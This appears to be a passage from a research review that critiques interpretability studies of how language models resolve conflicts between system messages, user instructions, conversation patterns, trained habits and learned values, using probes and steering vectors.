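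But this baseline is too weak. It adds up a separate effect for each of these facts, so it can't represent the possibility that, when the first constraint is in the system message, the model follows it in one conflict but not in another. Such reversals are likely because which constraint counts as first is arbitrary. The activations surely contain the actual constraints and their positions, and a probe could use them to predict which constraint the model usually follows in each arrangement. A fairer baseline would have a separate term for each combination of conflict and arrangement.

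The results for other models should also be read with caution. The best probes reached 95% on Qwen2.5-7B and 93% on gpt-oss-20b. The Qwen probe read the last token of the answer, and by then the answer itself shows which side of the conflict the model followed. The gpt-oss probe read the first token. Probes trained and tested within one category of constraint averaged only 68% in Qwen and 65% in gpt-oss, and they mostly failed on other categories. These weaker results would make sense if the probes trained on all the conflicts relied partly on differences between the conflicts.

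Even if we could perfectly predict which competing influence a model follows, we would learn little about the one it doesn't follow. An overridden system constraint could have left no trace in the model beyond the fact that it was overridden.

### Why the best classifier steered badly

Steering gives better evidence about the losing instruction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose four conflicts (JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings") and trained a logistic-regression probe for each at layer 12. They averaged the four directions and added the result to the residual stream while Llama generated its answers. System compliance rose from 0.132 to 0.530. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance to only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition.

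If $\mu_{\text{sys}}$ and $\mu_{\text{user}}$ are the average activations for the two outcomes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each outcome, that direction is

$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{sys}} - \mu_{\text{user}})$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ removes noise that makes the outcomes hard to distinguish. Suppose an activation is $(s + n,\, n)$, where $s$ is 1 if the system wins and −1 if the user wins, and $n$ is noise. The average activations for the two outcomes differ only in the first coordinate, but the best classifier uses the direction $(1, -1)$, which subtracts the second coordinate from the first and recovers $s$ exactly. If later layers use only the first coordinate, half of this vector's squared length has no effect on them. Adding the vector also breaks the usual relation between the two coordinates, which may disrupt the model.

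With thousands of coordinates, much more of a step can be wasted. Across Llama's layers, the absolute cosine between $\theta$ and the plain difference in means averaged 0.022, and at that cosine a step of length 7 along $\theta$ moves the activation only about 0.15 along the difference in means. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a logistic-regression probe trained on all the conflicts also had a low cosine with that difference (0.069), yet it pointed in nearly the same direction as the average that steered well. The study did not steer with the difference in means, which would have been a useful comparison.

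Averaging probably helped because each probe also picked up features of its own conflict. Suppose each of the four directions has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with a common direction, and the rest of each is at right angles to the others. The cosine between their average and the common direction is then

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.75/4}} \approx 0.76$$

The results fit this. At a strength of 5, the four probes reached 0.11 to 0.26 separately, and their average reached 0.395.

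### What steering recovers

The compliance figures count only coherent answers, because the automatic checks can score incoherent ones as compliant. In one setting, 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops, yet the checks gave a compliance rate of 27.6%. But excluding incoherent answers can also inflate the rate. If 13 of 100 answers follow the system and steering turns 60 of the others into nonsense, compliance rises from 13% to 33% even though the number of compliant answers hasn't changed. The number of coherent answers at each steering strength therefore matters as much as the rate.

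The gains also differed by conflict. When the system message asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, steering raised compliance with the system message to 0.85. When the requests were swapped, compliance stayed near zero. A vector that pushed every answer towards plain English, regardless of who asked for it, would produce the same results. Steering also changed the tense in only one of the two arrangements, and the automatic check counted at least one future-tense answer as present tense.

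The lists and opening words are more informative, because compliance exceeded 0.65 in both arrangements. One fixed vector made Llama begin with whichever word the system message required, "Hello" or "Greetings". The vector can't specify both words, so the model must have taken the right one from the system message. In these cases, the losing instruction was still available to the model and could determine the answer.

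This is good evidence, but it comes from one model and two simple conflicts. The researchers also steered on the same four conflicts they had used to find the direction, so steering may not work on the other 37.

### Authority and consensus

Instructions can also gain influence from the source they are attributed to. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) compared two kinds of conflict in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 120,000 prompts with constraints on language, length or keywords. In the first kind, the system message conflicted with the user message. In the second, a single user message contained conflicting instructions attributed to a CEO and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority.

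Probes could predict the outcome in all these settings, but the direction for system–user conflicts was nearly at right angles to the directions for the other three. Zeng takes this as a sign that Llama represents the two kinds of conflict differently. The prompt layout could also explain the difference, since only the system–user prompts split the instructions between two messages.

Zeng then estimated how much the attention heads' output from each instruction directly raised the score of the first word of the answer. If $C_A$ is the contribution of the instruction with higher status and $C_B$ that of the other, its share is

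$$S_A = \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_B}$$

The higher-status instruction had at least as large a share as the other in 71% of the consensus prompts, but in only 6.5% of the system–user prompts. The two instructions pushed in opposite directions in 16% of the consensus prompts and 26% of the system–user ones. Zeng writes that the majority's instruction reliably won whenever there was such a conflict. The figure behind this is 71.74%, which is a tendency and not a rule. (The table's caption describes it as a share of all prompts, which is impossible if only 16% had a conflict.)

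The formula can also give the wrong result for which instruction won. If $C_A = 1$ and $C_B = -3$, then $S_A = -0.5$ and $S_B = 1.5$, so the second instruction appears to have won even though it lowered the score of the word the model produced. It is also often hard to tell from the first word of an answer whether the answer will contain ten sentences.

Zeng also subtracted the average activation for system–user prompts from the average for consensus prompts and steered with the difference, hoping to make Llama obey the system message. In the test, Llama had to name the capital of China, with one message requiring fewer than five words and the other more than thirty. Stronger steering shortened the answer regardless of which message required the short one. Zeng concludes from individual cases that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role, and compares it with attention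 boosting. But the word counts alone suggest that the vector simply makes answers shorter.

### An instruction against the conversation so far

The assistant's previous answers in a conversation can conflict with an instruction, even if no other instruction does. Camassa and Shiller began each conversation with a user instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". They then inserted between 1 and 50 turns in which the assistant answered "EU", and asked a new question. Across 13 models and 16 instructions, they measured how often the next answer followed the instruction instead of the pattern.

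For five instructions that required a fixed word or sentence, average compliance ranged from 1% in Qwen3 235B to 99% in Llama 3.3 70B. After three contrary turns, only six of the 13 models still complied more than half the time. Eight other instructions asked for translations, code, a persona or a stated preference, and average compliance with these was 43%, compared with 27% for the first five. Personas were in the group with higher compliance, but that group's average also covers very different tasks.

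To see why, Camassa and Shiller tested three models on two more kinds of instruction. One required the model to read the question and classify it in a single word. The other required the model to write a few varied sentences on a set topic, whatever the question was.

| Instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "USA" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question in one word | 20% | 17% | 93% |
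| Write facts on a set topic (average of two topics) | 41% | 87% | 62% |
| The eight task-based instructions | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Gemma and GPT-5.2 clearly complied more when the answers varied, while having to engage with the question made little difference. Llama complied less when the answers varied. Camassa and Shiller say its high compliance left little room for differences, but a fall from 99% to 62% is large.

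They suggest that Llama may resist fixed patterns so well because Meta emphasizes system prompts. That seems unlikely, because the instruction was in a user message, and Llama 3.3 70B was among the models that gave the system message less weight in the tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues. Resisting a pattern and deferring to the system message are apparently separate abilities.

The study contains no internal analysis, but Camassa and Shiller conjecture that induction heads copy a repeated word very effectively, while function vectors sustain tasks with varied answers. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed heads of both types from 12 models and found that learning from examples depends mainly on the heads behind function vectors, especially in larger models. This complicates the conjecture, since a series of French translations is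 a set of examples and function-vector heads could therefore support the pattern as well as the instruction.

Instructions and examples may still use different attention heads. Davidson and colleagues found that the heads most important for instructions also help somewhat with examples, while those most important for examples are less useful for instructions. Removing the example heads when the examples conflict with the instruction would show whether the pattern in the examples loses its influence and the model follows the instruction again.

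For now, the best sign that a model can still have access to an instruction it doesn't follow comes from its written reasoning. In one case, Hermes-4 70B reasoned that it should answer "USA", resolved to do so from then on, and then answered "EU", which looks like a failure to act on the instruction. In another, it seemed to reinterpret the instruction, deciding that the user must have meant French when asking for Russian because all the earlier answers were in French. The answers alone would not distinguish these two cases, although written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind an answer. Reasoning also raised this model's compliance with fixed-output instructions from 2% to 68%.

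Compliance also varied by training stage. In OLMo 3.1 32B, compliance with the task-based instructions was 4% after supervised fine-tuning and 22% after preference training (DPO). Reinforcement learning added no further improvement. The effectiveness of instruction function vectors followed a similar pattern in OLMo-2 7B, so more effective vectors could be one reason for the better compliance, although the two results come from different models.

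### An instruction against a trained habit

A habit isn't part of the prompt, so researchers can test it against an instruction only by asking for something the model wouldn't normally do. Besides their multiple-choice and arithmetic tests, Farajidizaji and Raina asked models to give the opposite of a text's true sentiment. As with multiple-choice questions, the larger Qwen3.5 models were much better at overriding the habit. On texts each model had classified correctly under the ordinary instruction, the 0.8-billion-parameter model still gave the true sentiment 94% to 98% of the time when asked for the opposite, compared with 2% to 9% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

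Counting only the texts a model had classified correctly can lower the measured failure rate considerably. On one set of short informal texts, the largest model returned the true sentiment for 10% of all texts when asked for the opposite. In most of these cases, the model had misjudged the text and followed the instruction by reversing its wrong judgement, which produced the right label. It misjudged about 10% of the texts overall. Among the texts it had judged correctly, it failed to give the opposite sentiment less than 3% of the time.

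Improvement with model size was also uneven. On sentences from financial news, the failure rate rose from 33% at 4 billion parameters to 57% at 9 billion, then fell to 2%. At 9 billion parameters, the standard deviation across the three wordings of the instruction was 47 points, so whether the model followed the instruction or the habit could depend on phrasing. The arithmetic results for small models are even less reliable. The smallest model solved only about 9% of the 180 MultiArith problems under the ordinary instruction, so its failure rate is based on roughly 16 problems per wording.

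This study measures only behaviour, but it shows that the largest model still used its knowledge of the right answer when an instruction overrode its habit of giving that answer. When told to choose a wrong option, the model picked the right one far less often than chance, so it must have worked out which one was right.

We can't make the same inference for values, because a model can recommend a risky career without working out what a cautious adviser would have said. We would have to examine the model's activations to find out whether it still represents the cautious advice while recommending the risky career.

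### When the prompt opposes a learned value

Prompting a model to hold a value it has already learned is a poor test of the prompt's influence, because the model's answers have little room to change. Suppose a learned value and a prompt each contribute 3 to the log-odds that an answer favours a value. If they agree, the prompt raises the share of such answers from 95% to 99.8%. If the prompt names the opposite value, it raises the share of answers favouring that opposite value from 5% to 50%. The prompt shifts the log-odds by 3 in both cases, but the change in percentage points is about ten times as large in the second.

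Camassa and Shiller's results allow a rough version of this calculation. When the instruction called for a fixed sentence that suited the model's values or knowledge (such as "I love being helpful") and the pattern contradicted it, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two sentences, it did so 6% of the time. If the disposition adds $D$ to the log-odds in the first case and subtracts it in the second, then

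$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{0.87}{0.13} - \ln\frac{0.06}{0.94}\right) \approx 2.3$$

The instruction and the pattern nearly cancelled out, with a net effect of −0.4, so the disposition mostly decided the result. These figures are averages over many conversation lengths, and other models behaved differently. When models were told to express a liking or dislike for being helpful within longer answers, five of the 13 followed the instruction that opposed their training more often than the one that agreed with it.

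*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to following such a conflict inside a model. In its ten-turn conversations, an assistant and a simulated user promoted either the same value or opposing ones. The opposing pairs were Universalism and Power, and Self-Direction and Security. The assistants were Qwen3-14B and the Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Without steering, all three leaned towards Universalism and Self-Direction. The researchers steered the assistants with a system prompt or by adding a vector, and also tried versions of both methods that adapted during the conversation.

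After each turn, a linear probe gave a score for each value, and the researchers tracked the difference:

$$A_t = z_t^{a} - z_t^{b}$$

$a$ is the value the models favoured at the start. When the assistant and the user promoted opposing values, the side that matched this initial preference usually prevailed. Some effects also faded. In Llama-3.1-8B, $A_t$ moved by 1.25 towards Self-Direction between the first turn and the last, even though the system prompt and the user both promoted Security. This figure measures change, not the final position, so it may mean only that the prompt had its largest effect at the start. But it suggests that a test with a single answer can overstate how well a value prompt works.

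When the user and the assistant promoted the same value, steering the assistant added little to the user's influence in Qwen and the smaller Llama. We would expect this if agreement leaves little room for a further effect.

The difference between the scores doesn't show what happens to the losing value. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same difference as 0.5 and −0.5, although both values are prominent in the first case and the losing value is below average in the second. Reporting the scores separately would solve this. A harder problem is that the probe reads the last token of the whole conversation, so the scores may reflect the user's words as well as the assistant's. The probe also has only one direction for each value and can't distinguish a stated value from a learned one.

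Han and colleagues extracted separate vectors for stated and learned values but did not track them when the two kinds of value conflicted. No study seems to have tracked the stated vector for one value and the learned vector for its opposite while a model answered.

A researcher could tell a model that favours Universalism to value Power, and fit both vectors to the activation $h_t$ at each token of the answer:

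$$h_t - \bar{h} \approx \alpha_t\, v_{S,\text{Power}} + \beta_t\, v_{L,\text{Universalism}}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation in answers without a value prompt. If $\alpha_t$ rises while $\beta_t$ stays the same, the prompt has added Power without suppressing Universalism. Measuring each vector separately could mislead. If both have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5, an activation that contains only Power will score −0.5 for Universalism, as if the model had suppressed it.

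Adding the learned vector for Power would show whether the prompt also draws on what the model learned about that value, but this would be difficult because a value's stated and learned vectors can be very similar. Han and colleagues report that projecting out one of these vectors from the other removed 32% to 73% of its norm. If this refers to length, the cosines between the two vectors range from about 0.73 to 0.96. At 0.96, a little noise could make a stated value look like a learned one, so researchers would do better to start with the values whose two vectors differ most.
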